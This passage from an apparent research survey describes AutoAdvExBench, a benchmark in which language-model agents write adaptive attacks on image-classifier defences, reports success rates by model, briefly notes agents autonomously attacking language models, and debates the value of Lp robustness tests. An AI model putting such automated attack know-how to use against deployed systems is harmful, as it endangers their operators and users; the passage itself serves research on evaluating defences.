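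Language models can also read a defence's code and write new code to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well they do this. The researchers narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 that proposed clearly different defences and linked to code. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of work. The final benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 exercises from a Google course whose developers had rewritten published defences to be as simple as possible.

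For each defence, the model receives the paper, the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on clean images. Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because the collection includes some adversarially trained defences, and those such as TRADES keep more than half of their clean accuracy under every known attack.

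General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team then wrote an agent that split the job into four steps, and counted how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one:

1. Rewrite the defence as a function that turns an image into class probabilities (31).
2. Make that function differentiable (22).
3. Run FGSM successfully (13).
4. Extend it to PGD (11).

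Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the model started on the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version does not have. Other failures involved the problem that adaptive attacks are meant to solve. In one case, an operation had no gradient, so the model substituted a made-up one, the sum of the pixels, which gave no useful direction.

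The conference version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added newer models. The table gives the share of defences broken.

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises use ideas from published defences, so much of the gap must come from the difficulty of working with messy research code rather than a lack of attack methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences.

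These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show what current models can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help wrote attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2020 claim still holds for fixed sets of attacks, but it now looks too strong as a claim about automation in general.

### Is the Lp problem worth measuring?

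All these tests assume that an attacker makes small changes directly to the pixels. Few real attackers work under that limit. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the attacker needs the altered program to keep working but has no reason to keep the change small. They also doubt that many real attackers would try to fool self-driving cars, the usual example, because they would gain little financially. For these reasons, they call the Lp setting "highly limited".

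They still defend it as a clear test and a minimum requirement. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small Lp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a high ranking on RobustBench does not make a network safe to deploy.

Lp robustness may not be necessary against an attacker who can do less than the Lp attacker. Someone who has to print a picture and hold it in front of a camera, for example, cannot set each pixel exactly and may not know the network's weights, so a network could fail the white-box Lp test and still resist that person. The claim that Lp robustness is necessary assumes that realistic attackers can do at least as much as the Lp attacker, so it is more convincing for people who upload image files to a system whose weights are public.

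Carlini and colleagues give two reasons besides security to run the test: finding rare failures that random testing would miss, and measuring how far machine vision still is from human vision. Neither reason depends on whether a real attacker would stay within the perturbation budget.

Some evidence links Lp robustness to other useful properties. Among the RobustBench networks, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on corrupted images and on similar images from other sources. But they often had higher clean accuracy too, which could explain part of the pattern. Training for L∞ robustness made networks worse at detecting images that belonged to none of their classes.

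In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call small perturbations a "toy" problem, but say progress on it has been slow, often because of poor evaluations. They argue that newer work on language models is in a worse position because its problems are harder to solve and less clearly defined.
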